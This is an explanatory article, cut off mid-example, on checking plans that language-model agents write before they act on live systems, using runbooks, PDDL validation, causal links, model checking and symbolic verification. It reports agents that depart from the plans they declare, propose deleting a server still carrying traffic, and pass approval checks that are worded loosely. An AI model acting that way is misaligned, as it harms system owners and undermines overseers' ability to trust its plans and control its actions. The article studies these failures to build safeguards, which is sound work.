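# Checking AI-generated plans before they act on live systems

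## Fixed logic and plans written at run time

For decades, software that changes live systems, such as databases, networks and factory lines, has run on fixed logic, meaning steps and branches that engineers wrote before the software ran. Companies now give some of this work to agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through software tools. An agent puts together its sequence of actions at run time, often for a situation nobody has tested. Checking such a plan means working out what the whole sequence would do, and whether that is acceptable, before the first action reaches the live system. Many of the methods for doing this were developed for fixed logic and rely on features of it that an agent's plan may lack.

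### A controller, a runbook and a business workflow

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that drives valves, motors and signals. It runs one program repeatedly, and each repetition is called a scan cycle. As Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior explain in *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), the controller first copies all its sensor readings into memory. It then runs the program from top to bottom on that fixed copy, sends the results to the machinery, and finishes with housekeeping, which includes resetting a watchdog timer to confirm a healthy scan. A cycle usually takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. *Execution Rules*, a documentation page from the manufacturer Rockwell Automation, describes a flag that the controller sets when a cycle overruns its time.

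Because the inputs cannot change during a scan, the controller's behaviour can be described by one function, applied in each scan to the stored values and a new set of readings. A checker can therefore prove that no violation will ever occur, whatever the readings, by showing that none can occur in the first *k* scans and that any *k* consecutive scans without a violation are followed by another without one.

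Such proofs find mistakes that people miss. In *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior examine a program that ships with a commercial controller board. Its two lines of logic should switch on a stairwell light when someone presses a button. When the button is pressed, one instruction sets a variable to true, and in the same scan the next instruction reads that value and sets it back to false. The button can therefore never turn the light on, and the diagram doesn't show this fault. Engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, have used a checker named PLCverif since 2019. Dantas and colleagues report that it found safety violations in an accelerator's interlock system that had passed manual review. Engineers can also use ordinary tests, but these take some care because the program carries memory from one scan to the next. According to *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026),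 a test has to specify the input sequence, the starting values, the passage of time and the scans to observe.

A runbook is a procedure for an operations task, and cloud providers let engineers store one as an executable file. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a runbook's steps run in order and each performs a single action, according to AWS's *Creating your own runbooks*. A step can branch on an earlier result, and a failed step stops the run unless it names another step to jump to. AWS rejects a new runbook that uses an unsupported comparison, and before running one it checks for infinite loops and reports the steps involved, according to its *Using conditional statements in runbooks*. AWS's *Systems Manager Automation Runbook Reference* also describes a step that engineers can add to pause the run until named people approve it.

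Take a runbook for a failing database. Server A is failing and still carries the users' traffic. Server B is its replica, a second server that continuously copies A's data. Four tools are available: *snapshot* saves a copy of a server's data, *promote* turns a replica into a main server that accepts writes, *redirect* sends traffic to a different server, and *delete* removes a server with everything on it. The engineers' runbook reads:

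1. snapshot A
2. promote B
3. redirect traffic to B
4. delete A

Most of the engineers' knowledge is in the order of the steps. The snapshot comes first because B may be a few seconds behind. B has to accept writes before traffic reaches it, and A is deleted last, when nobody depends on it. A production runbook would also stop new writes to A before the snapshot, but this example omits that step. Colleagues can review these four lines, rehearse them on a spare pair of servers and require approval before the deletion.

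Business workflows run on a larger scale and more slowly, and they involve people. Companies often draw them in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, in which boxes stand for activities and diamonds for points where the work splits or joins. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains that the diagram defines how work progresses, while different kinds of software can perform the individual activities. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that explores every state such a diagram can reach. It checks that any running case can finish, that nothing is left over when it does, and that every activity can happen in at least one case. Each check took 10 milliseconds or less on eight realistic diagrams, two of which had faults. One of the faulty diagrams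 showed a credit-scoring process that could get stuck before finishing.

This exhaustive search takes much longer as parallel branches are added. A diagram with *n* parallel branches of *m* activities each has (*m* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> + 3 states in the tool's encoding, and the check took almost nine seconds for 20 branches of one activity each. The tool also checks only the flow of control, so a process whose diagram passes can still pay out the wrong amount.

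Fixed logic often contains errors. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found flaws such as deadlocks in over 20% of the workflows in a reference collection from the software company SAP. The advantage of fixed logic is that an organisation can review, test and certify one version and then deploy only that version, so nobody has to find the same fault twice.

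### Situations the engineers did not foresee

A failure at GitHub, the code-hosting company, shows the limits of this assurance. GitHub ran its databases under Orchestrator, a program that follows rules about configuration and location to pick which replica to promote. GitHub (2016) wrote that its engineers built trust in the procedure by continuously testing failovers. In October 2018, maintenance work cut a network link for 43 seconds. Orchestrator promoted replicas on the other side of the United States, and applications began writing to them as soon as the link came back. The old servers held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the new ones, which were now accepting writes of their own, so engineers could not safely switch back. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

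According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), Orchestrator "behaved as configured", but the applications could not cope with the delay of cross-country database calls. The company had not previously seen an internal network break of this size, and Orchestrator's rules were written without such a case in mind. Afterwards GitHub planned to forbid promotion across regions. Fixed logic usually improves this way, with a new rule added after each incident.

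Smaller surprises are more common. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a fixed procedure in Microsoft's cloud network that broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system switched to a version of the procedure in which a language model read the new format, and the work continued. Office workers handle such cases with what *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) calls workarounds, deliberate departures from the official process to get the job done. Operators like agents because agents can also adapt when a fixed procedure fails.

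### How an agent turns a goal into actions

An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language, such as "server A is failing, keep the service up". A surrounding program gives the model this goal, a description of each tool, and observations such as alarms and log lines. The model replies with a tool call, which is one request to a program or interface, with its arguments, such as *promote* with the argument B. The surrounding program executes the call and returns the result, and the model produces the next call. The record of actions and results from one execution is called a trace.

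The model may not take the same path twice. Citing earlier work, *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) notes that small variations in a model's output can lead to different sequences of actions. Malik puts reproducibility at about 50% for agent-run procedures and 100% for fixed ones. A successful rehearsal is therefore much weaker evidence for an agent than for a runbook. How much a checker can examine in advance depends on which of three designs the agent follows.

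In the most restrictive design, the model selects a procedure that people have already written. Cisco's *Optimizing NOC Operations Through an Agentic Approach* (2025), a vendor's white paper, describes a troubleshooting agent that retrieves a written guide and follows it step by step, with human approval when needed. For the failing database, the agent would pick the four-line runbook and fill in the names A and B. Engineers can check the runbook months ahead, but not the agent's choice of runbook or the names it fills in. If the agent swapped A and B, it would delete the healthy server. Cisco's agent also reasons about the output of each step, so it could stray from the guide. Running the procedure as code would prevent that. The white paper gives no figures on how often the agent picks the right guide.

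In a second design, the model writes a whole plan before it acts. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls this plan-then-execute. This design gives a checker the most information at run time, because software can examine the order of all the steps and the state they would end in before anything changes on the live system. But the plan is rigid, since it relies on what the model knew at the start. If the promotion of B fails, the remaining steps may be harmful.

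The agent may also depart from the plan it wrote. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then passed each plan to an ordinary step-by-step agent as guidance. A rule-based program compared the plan with the record of the agent's actions and counted it as followed if every step it could match happened in the declared order. The models followed between 12% and 45% of their plans on three sets of tasks, covering simulated household chores, web pages and software repair, and 42% to 68% on a fourth set, also on the web. Longer plans were followed much less often. In one of the web tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

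These were fairly small open-weight models, and stronger ones may well do better. But the test was lenient, because it allowed any number of extra actions between the planned ones, and on a live system one extra deletion can do serious damage. Checking a plan is worth little unless something takes the choice away from the model and forces the agent to run only that plan. When Oota and colleagues replaced the general-purpose agent with executors that enforced the declared type of plan, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%.

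In the third design, widely known as ReAct, the model decides one action at a time and looks at each result before choosing the next. This design adapts best to surprises but leaves the least to check, because a checker sees only the next tool call and the trace so far. When the agent asks to promote B, the checker cannot know that the agent will delete A next. The checker can stop an action that is plainly wrong at that moment, but it cannot tell whether the sequence will reach the goal.

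### A plan nobody tested

Suppose a model writes this plan for the failing database:

1. promote B
2. delete A
3. redirect traffic to B

Every action in the plan also appears in the engineers' runbook. But between the second and third steps, users' requests go to a server that no longer exists, and if the redirect fails, they keep going there. Any writes that B had not yet received are lost because there is no snapshot. In GitHub's incident, for example, one of its busiest database clusters had 954 such writes. GitHub could recover them from logs because the old servers still existed.

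To find the fault automatically, a checker needs a description of the situation. The state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Here, A carries traffic, B is a replica and no snapshot exists. An action's preconditions are what must be true before it, and its effects are what it changes. *Promote B* requires B to be a replica and makes B accept writes. A system model is the formal description of states, actions, preconditions and effects that the checker uses. A rule is a formal statement of what a plan must or must not do. Safety rules require that something bad never happens ("no one deletes a server that carries traffic"), while liveness rules require that something eventually does happen ("traffic reaches a server that accepts writes"). Many checkers turn all this into logical constraints and use a solver, a program that decides whether the constraints can all be true together.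 A checker is sound if it never passes a plan that breaks the rules, provided its system model is right. If B is lagging and the model doesn't include lag, a sound checker can pass a plan that loses data.

Other protections work during or after execution. A runtime monitor inspects each action just before it runs and can block it. When a change is written, a commit check tests whether it is still allowed. The blast radius of an action is the part of the system it could harm. Rollback means returning the system to an earlier state. A second redirect can undo the first, but if A is deleted without a snapshot, there is no saved state to restore.

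### Four questions about a plan

People often ask whether a plan is "correct", and the word covers four separate questions. The model's three-step plan gets different answers to them.

The plan can run if each step's preconditions hold when its turn comes. B is a replica, so the promotion works. A exists, so the deletion works, unless the database service blocks the deletion of a server in use. B is accepting writes by then, so the redirect works. An agent that executed this plan would see three successful results.

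A checker can only test the plan against rules that somebody wrote down. The plan breaks two rules, "no one deletes a server that carries traffic" and "every deletion follows a snapshot", but a checker would pass it if neither were on file. The engineers never needed to write these rules in their runbook because the order of its steps already satisfied them. Much operational knowledge is implicit in runbooks in this way.

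Both plans achieve the goal if the goal is a final state in which B serves the traffic and A is gone. A test of only the final state would show no difference between them except the missing snapshot. The harm comes from the intermediate states and the data that never reached B.

The last question is whether the plan does what the user wanted, and even the engineers' runbook may not. Someone who wrote "keep the service up" may have wanted A left in place so that a colleague could find out why it was failing. No checker can settle this from the plan and the rules alone, because the rules are themselves someone's attempt to say what they want. For example, Dantas and colleagues first tried the rule that a stairwell light is on only if the motion sensor or the manual switch is on. The checker found a violation one scan after the sensor's pulse, when the timer was still holding the light on. The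 program was correctly keeping the light on for 20 seconds, as a stairwell light should, so the mistake was in the rule.

### Letting models reason and fixed logic execute

Vendors and some researchers propose that the model interpret the situation and suggest what to do, and that fixed logic carry it out. In Bhansali's *Beyond Deterministic Automation*, written for the network automation software vendor Itential, the model selects or writes "atomic actions". These are small scripts or commands that include their own checks before and after, and declare their side effects and how to reverse them. The automation platform may run an action only after people and software have tested and signed it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, argue for a similar separation in telecom networks, where the authority to make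 changes stays outside the model.

The proposal has merits. A tested script will not contain an invented command, and limiting the model to approved actions removes many possible errors. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a version that goes further, in which the model writes the code of a workflow once. After the code passes security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks, it runs without a model in control, and engineers can review it like any other fixed logic.

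Bhansali's page is a vendor's case for its product and contains no measurements. Malik reports measurements from a Microsoft system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. The system starts with agent-run procedures and turns them into fixed ones as they succeed repeatedly. The last stage requires at least 50 successful runs and a human review of the logic. After eight months, about 45% of executions used fully fixed procedures, and 30% used a model only to interpret or classify. Fewer than 5% of repairs were false positives, and customers noticed none of them. The figures are Microsoft's own, and there was no controlled comparison. Malik also argues that safety improves at each stage because the procedures become more reproducible, but this holds only to the extent that the procedures are correct, since a fixed procedure also repeats its mistakes.

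The division of labour leaves the sequence of actions open. *Promote*, *delete* and *redirect* can each be a tested, signed atomic action, and the plan that deletes A too early uses only these actions. A check for live traffic inside *delete* would catch the error if someone thought to write it, and Bhansali's design has a place for one. But testing each action separately does little to show whether a model will put them in the right order, name the right servers, or choose actions that the situation calls for. The problem is worst for new incidents, which have no tested procedure. In Malik's system, agents still ran a quarter of executions after eight months, with a person approving each write as the safeguard.

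*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on agents for network and cloud operations up to August 2026 and found 13 operational systems with published evaluations. Eight only read data, and five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. None of the 13 had been tested through the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

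## Checking a plan step by step and finding steps that contradict each other

Validation, the oldest independent check on a plan, comes from classical AI planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that find sequences of actions. A validator starts from the known state and computes what each step would change, in order, without touching the live system.

### Actions as preconditions and effects

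A validator needs a description of each action, and most planning software still describes actions much as STRIPS did. STRIPS (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, gave every action a precondition and two lists, one of the facts it adds to the state and one of the facts it deletes. Any fact on neither list stays the same. An earlier system had needed separate statements for the facts an action leaves alone, such as a box staying in place while the robot moves. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean nearly 50,000 statements.

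The four database tools fit this form:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot *x* | *x* exists | a snapshot of *x* exists | nothing |
| promote *x* | *x* exists; *x* is a replica | *x* accepts writes | *x* is a replica |
| redirect traffic to *x* | *x* exists; *x* accepts writes | traffic goes to *x* | traffic goes to any other server |
| delete *x* | *x* exists; a snapshot of *x* exists; no traffic goes to *x* | nothing | *x* exists |

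The last two preconditions of *delete* are the two rules that the model's plan breaks. A rule about a single action can often go into that action's description as a precondition.

Planning researchers usually write such descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998. In PDDL, *delete* looks like this, with `?s` standing for any server:

```
(:action delete
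  :parameters (?s - server)
  :precondition (and (server-exists ?s)
                     (has-snapshot ?s)
                     (not (gets-traffic ?s)))
  :effect (not (server-exists ?s)))
```

PDDL describes actions separately from the particular problem, which consists of the objects, the starting state and the goal. A company could therefore describe its tools once and supply only the state and the goal for each incident. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) extends the language to numbers and time. Under its definition of a valid plan, a validator has to establish that the plan can run from start to finish and that its final state satisfies the goal.

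The best-known validator is VAL. Its developers built it for the 2002 International Planning Competition, where organisers had about 5,000 plans to check. Researchers still use it to grade plans that language models write.

### Checking both database plans

For a plan without parallel steps or durations, the algorithm is short:

```
state = starting state
for each step in the plan:
    if any precondition of the step is false in state:
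        reject the plan; report the step and the precondition
    state = (state minus what the step removes) plus what it adds
if the goal is true in state: accept the plan
else: reject the plan; report what is missing from the goal
```

The engineers' runbook passes. The goal is that traffic goes to B and that A no longer exists.

| Step | Preconditions | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A and B exist; traffic goes to A; B is a replica |
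| 1. snapshot A | all true | A and B exist; traffic goes to A; B is a replica; a snapshot of A exists |
| 2. promote B | all true | A and B exist; traffic goes to A; B accepts writes; a snapshot of A exists |
| 3. redirect traffic to B | all true | A and B exist; traffic goes to B; B accepts writes; a snapshot of A exists |
| 4. delete A | all true | B exists; traffic goes to B; B accepts writes; a snapshot of A exists |

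The model's plan fails at its second step:

| Step | Preconditions | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A and B exist; traffic goes to A; B is a replica |
| 1. promote B | all true | A and B exist; traffic goes to A; B accepts writes |
| 2. delete A | "a snapshot of A exists" is false; "no traffic goes to A" is false | plan rejected |
| 3. redirect traffic to B | not reached | |

Without the two preconditions that came from rules, the validator would accept this plan, because every step could run and the final state would satisfy the goal.

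Rejecting a plan without explanation does little to help an agent fix it. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) added advice listing what would have to be true at the failing step. For the model's plan, the advice would be to make "a snapshot of A exists" true and "traffic goes to A" false. Howey and colleagues point out that finding actions to do this can be as hard as planning from scratch. They repair a plan automatically only when a suitable action is already in the plan or only one action could supply the missing fact. Both conditions hold here, because the redirect is already in the plan, one step too late, and only *snapshot A* can produce the snapshot.

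The repaired plan would pass if the snapshot came at any point before the deletion. A snapshot from last week would also pass, because the description doesn't include a snapshot's age.

### Steps that undo each other

A validator reports the step whose precondition fails, but in a 40-step plan the mistake may be much earlier, in a step that removed a fact the failing step needed. Planning programs find such conflicts by recording which step supplies each precondition. Each record, called a causal link, consists of a fact, the step that supplies it and the step that needs it. Any step that removes the fact and could run between those two threatens the link.

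The runbook has these links:

| Fact | Supplied by | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| A exists | starting state | snapshot A, delete A |
| B exists | starting state | promote B, redirect traffic to B |
| B is a replica | starting state | promote B |
| B accepts writes | promote B | redirect traffic to B |
| a snapshot of A exists | snapshot A | delete A |
| no traffic goes to A | redirect traffic to B | delete A |

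The links show which parts of the order matter. No link connects *snapshot A* with *promote B*, and neither step removes anything the other needs, so in this system model they can run in either order. In the AI's plan, *delete A* needs two facts that no earlier step supplies.

Links are also useful when two agents work on the same system. Suppose a second agent, whose job is to cut costs, notices that B carries no traffic and writes a plan to snapshot B and then delete it. A validator that checks each plan separately against the starting state accepts both this plan and the runbook, but the two plans cannot both run. *Redirect traffic to B* requires B to exist, so *delete B* would have to come after it. But *delete B* also requires B to carry no traffic, and the redirect sends traffic there, so *delete B* would also have to come before *redirect traffic to B*.

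A checker could instead try every way of interleaving the two plans. There are 15 ways for a plan of four steps and one of two, but 184,756 for two plans of ten steps each. Checking the links takes far less work, since the checker only compares each link with each step that removes its fact. The link check can be too strict, because a third step might restore the fact in time, for example by creating a new replica. The checker would then have to record that step as the new supplier before accepting the plan. The link check also requires both plans before either starts, and both have to use the same names for the same servers.

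In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues instead use causal links to guide agents as they carry out a plan. In their travel-booking system, a classical planner decides the order of the bookings and language model agents make them. Each agent receives the links for its step, so that it can choose a flight or hotel that suits the later bookings. A booking can still succeed but violate the plan's requirements, which the researchers call a contradiction error. These errors mostly arise because the agent sees details, such as times and prices, that the planner's simpler description leaves out. A separate module therefore checks the state after every booking and can trigger replanning. The work is a demonstration in one domain, so it gives little idea of how often the links prevent errors.

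Steps that run at the same time need a stricter test, because any of them could take effect first. Under Fox and Long's rule of no moving targets, two actions may run together only if neither adds or removes a fact that appears in the other's preconditions, and neither adds a fact that the other removes. *Snapshot A* and *promote B* pass this test. *Redirect traffic to B* and *delete A* fail because the deletion depends on where traffic goes, which the redirect changes. Two actions may both add to the same total, but one may not set a number while the other reads it.

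The rule sometimes forbids harmless combinations. In Fox and Long's example, one action needs *p* or *q*, and another needs *p* and removes it. If both facts hold, the actions could safely run together, because *q* would still satisfy the first. Fox and Long reject the pair anyway, because allowing such cases would seem to require checking the preconditions and effects in every possible order. Their simpler test runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the actions.

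Many operations also take time. PDDL2.1 represents such an operation by its start, its end and any conditions that must hold in between. If a ten-minute snapshot requires A to exist throughout, deleting A in the fifth minute makes the plan invalid. Gradual change is harder to check. Howey and colleagues applied VAL to operations planning for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery had to stay above a minimum charge while solar panels refilled it and several activities drained it. The charge could be high enough at the start and end of an activity and still fall too low in the middle. VAL computes the charge over time and looks for the points where it crosses the minimum. Similarly, a disk could fill up during a backup and have space again afterwards.

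### Why checking costs less than planning

The validator goes through the plan once. At each step it looks up a few facts and changes a few, so its running time is roughly proportional to the plan's length. Checking the runbook takes eight precondition tests and two goal tests.

Finding a plan means searching the possible states. A system with *n* facts that can each be true or false has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so 30 facts allow more than a billion. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and researchers generally believe that none of them can be solved in polynomial time.

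Bylander's proof has two parts. The first shows that limited memory is enough to decide whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another. A program can try every possible halfway state and check each half of the plan the same way, with at most about *N*/2 steps in each. These checks nest only about log<sub>2</sub> *N* deep, so the program stores few states at once, although it may run for a very long time. The second part shows how to write the moves of any computer with limited memory as STRIPS actions, so a general planner could solve every problem in the class. The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

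Such a plan can be extremely long. If the facts are the *n* digits of a binary counter and each action adds one, getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 steps. A validator would need as many steps to check the plan, so checking is fast only for plans of reasonable length, which the plans agents write for operations work usually are. Bylander's theorem describes the worst case, but planning programs solve many practical problems in seconds.

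The main argument for having a model propose plans and a validator check them is that checking a plan takes almost no computation compared with finding one. The model can find a plan by any method, including a lucky guess. But the validator checks only the plan it is given, so ten rejections don't show whether an eleventh plan would work or whether the goal is impossible.

### Unknown facts, uncertain effects and scripts

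Basic validation assumes that the starting state is fully known and that each action always has the same effects. Both assumptions often fail in live systems.

A validator can handle missing facts by marking each fact as true, false or unknown, and rejecting any step whose precondition is unknown. If nobody knows whether B is a replica, the validator rejects the plan at *promote B*, and the agent can look up the answer and try again. This takes as little computation as before when preconditions are plain lists of facts and effects are always the same. It becomes harder when effects depend on the state, such as when a redirect happens only if a health check passes. With *k* unknown facts there may be 2<sup>*k*</sup> starting states, and in the worst case the validator has to consider them all.

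Uncertain effects multiply the ways a plan can run. If each of ten steps can succeed or time out, there are up to 1,024 possible runs. A fixed sequence of steps rarely works in all of them, so the plan needs branches, and a checker has to prove that every branch obeys the rules.

Arbitrary code is a more fundamental problem. Many agents have a tool that runs any script they write, so the tool has no fixed list of effects. No checker can determine for every script whether it will delete A. A script can run any program that doesn't touch A and then delete A, in which case it deletes A exactly when the program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 is impossible in general. Checkers can still analyse many particular scripts, but one that always gives an answer and never approves a harmful script has to reject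 some harmless ones. A validator can check an agent's plans much more thoroughly if the agent has narrow tools, such as *promote* and *redirect*, instead of a command line.

### How often models' plans pass

PlanBench, a set of planning problems from 2023, made validators a standard way to test language models. Early models often produced plans that looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones. The problems were small by planning standards. None had more than five blocks to rearrange or needed more than 16 steps to solve.

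Newer models do far better on much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, such as moving packages by truck and running an elevator. Some involved hundreds of objects, and some had known solutions of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the full PDDL description and had one attempt, without tools. VAL checked every plan. Classical planners had 30 minutes for each of the same tasks. The researchers also ran a version in which random strings replaced all the names.

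| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | With names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 (68%) | 231 (64%) |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 (65%) | 234 (65%) |
| GPT-5 | 205 (57%) | 152 (42%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 (44%) | 93 (26%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 (6%) | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Companies have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher. Still, the best model tested left 115 tasks unsolved, and its results varied widely by domain. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A classical planner that runs out of time normally returns nothing, while a language model may return a plan that looks complete but doesn't work.

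Scrambling the names had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro but a large effect on the weaker models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found a similar effect in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. When they renamed the facts in block-stacking problems without otherwise changing the problems, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. An agent may have the same difficulty at a company whose servers and tools have cryptic internal names.

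These scores do not translate directly into error rates for operations work. The tasks were mostly much longer than a database failover, which makes them harder, but the models also had an exact description of every action, which agents on live systems rarely have. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions on live systems. The researchers described 50 tasks in ordinary language, hid the PDDL version from the models and checked the plans with VAL. One of the five domains involved assigning traffic to servers with limited capacity.

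The tests covered only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of both. These are old models without training for long reasoning, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. How the plans failed is more informative. Of the failed plans, 89% contained a step whose preconditions were false, which a validator can catch before anything runs. Far fewer ran correctly but missed the goal. The same models did worse as agents that acted one step at a time, with a best result of 40%. The agents could check the current state at any point but did so before only 7% of their actions.

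*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tool-calling tasks from 22 areas. When the models had to write the whole plan in advance, GPT-5 produced a correct one in 74.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 71.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 64.1%. A language model graded these plans against reference solutions, so the figures are less reliable than VAL's verdicts. The grader found logical errors, such as missing prerequisites and steps in the wrong order, in 6% to 11% of these three models' plans. It found violations of instructions or task constraints more often, in 16% to 24%. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 77% to 55% when the researchers added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones.

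Models also write plans for impossible goals. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the older models recognised an impossible task in only 9% of attempts. Sun and colleagues made some tasks impossible by removing a required tool. GPT-5 declined 75% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 16%. A validator with an accurate model of the system would reject any plan for such a task, but the agent could keep proposing new ones until someone stopped it.

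## Proving that every branch of a plan obeys the rules

A validator simulates a single run, but plans for live systems often have to branch. A more careful plan for the failing database might check whether the snapshot succeeded, whether B has caught up with A and whether the promotion worked, and choose its next step based on each result. A plan with *k* independent yes-or-no branches has 2<sup>*k*</sup> paths, and a dangerous deletion may be on only one of them. Tools also return numbers, dates and text, so even one path can cover a huge number of possible results.

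### Rules about the order of events

To prove something about every path, a checker needs rules that can refer to time. Temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** ("globally") means that something is true at every moment of a run. **F** ("finally") means that it is true at some moment, now or later. Two rules for the database could look like this:

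- **G** (delete A → no traffic goes to A)
- **G** (promote B → **F** traffic goes to B)

No traffic may be going to A when the plan deletes it (a safety rule), and traffic must reach B at some point after the plan promotes it (a liveness rule). Temporal logic originally described runs that never end, but plans do end, so researchers use a version in which "later" means before the end of the plan. If a plan promotes B and then stops when the redirect fails, that branch breaks the liveness rule.

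*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. Thirteen of them used temporal logic, the most common formal basis.

### Searching a graph of states

Model checking automatically tests such rules on every path. The checker treats the plan as a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are steps between them. It turns each rule into a small machine that tracks each run of the plan. For the rule "delete A only after a snapshot", the machine has three conditions: no snapshot yet, snapshot taken, and rule broken. The checker then explores every reachable combination of a graph node and a machine condition. If it reaches "rule broken", the path that led there is a counterexample, which an agent can use to repair the plan. If it never does, every path obeys the rule.

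This search can be far shorter than listing every path, because branches often rejoin. A plan with 20 yes-or-no branches in a row, where both sides meet again before the next branch, has over a million paths but only 61 nodes. With the three-condition machine, the checker looks at no more than 183 combinations. The advantage shrinks when later steps depend on earlier results, because the checker then has to track those results, and each one can double the number of states.

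*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to workflow graphs that developers write in four libraries for building agents, including LangGraph and CrewAI. A node in such a graph may be a call to a language model, a tool or a human approval. The AgentProof software extracts the graph from the library and checks it before deployment. It therefore covers fixed workflows in which some steps use language models, but would not check a plan that a model writes during an incident.

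AgentProof runs six structural checks, including checks for steps with nowhere to go next, exits that no path reaches, and loops that never lead to an exit. An optional check tests whether every path to a sensitive tool includes human approval. It removes all human approval nodes from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, at least one path avoids approval.

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 small workflows of 5 to 12 nodes and included typical mistakes. Five of the workflows had structural mistakes, and AgentProof found them all. In one of the five, an agent drafted replies to ordinary emails and then stopped, because no arrow led from drafting to sending. Ten workflows had no human approval step, although some may not have needed one. Because the researchers chose the mistakes, these figures are little evidence of how common such mistakes are in practice.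 The checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. They also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow did not reveal.

One of the example rules is meant to ensure that someone approves each software deployment, but its form is "deploy, then eventually approve", which puts the approval after the deployment. Under the published definition, a violation occurs only if a second deployment comes before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never asks anyone would pass. The search without approval nodes would catch this workflow if the developer had listed deployment as a sensitive tool. In LangGraph, however, AgentProof identifies approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would misclassify a step called "manager approval" as a model call.

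AgentProof also ignores the conditions on branches and treats every path in the graph as possible. It therefore catches every forbidden path in the graph, but it can also raise false alarms about paths that no run could take, such as one that requires a booking to be both more and less than 24 hours old. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Treating unknown results as symbols

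A checker can account for branch conditions through symbolic verification, which treats unknown values as symbols. For example, *hours* might stand for any number a tool could return. The checker collects everything that must be true at a given point in the plan and uses a solver to determine whether a violation could still occur there. If the solver proves that none could, the rule holds at that point for all possible values. When a violation is possible, the solver can usually supply example values that cause it.

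*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to plans that a language model writes at run time. The system, Soteria, requires the model to write its plan in a small formal language, then translates the plan into a form that Dafny, an existing program verifier with a built-in solver, can check. If the check fails, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiment.

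A Soteria plan consists of named states. In each state, the plan takes at most one action, stores the result in a variable and moves on. If there are several ways to continue, conditions called guards determine which one the plan follows. Most actions are tool calls, but a plan can also leave a judgement to a language model, such as which flight to choose, and set a condition that the answer must meet. Dafny assumes the answer will meet this condition, and Soteria checks that it does when the plan runs.

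The main example is an airline agent that has to cancel a reservation. Two of the airline's rules matter here, in simplified form. Before cancelling, the agent must check that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. Suppose the model writes this plan, shown in simplified notation:

```
LOOKUP:        reservation = get_reservation(id)        -> CHECK_AGE
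CHECK_AGE:     hours = hours_since(reservation.booked)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:   if hours <= 24                           -> DO_CANCEL
               otherwise                                -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:     cancel_reservation(id, reason)           -> DONE

DONE:          end, task completed
NOT_PERMITTED: end, nothing changed
```

The plan applies the 24-hour limit but leaves out the check for flown flights. The airline's software would carry out the cancellation anyway, because it does not enforce the policy.

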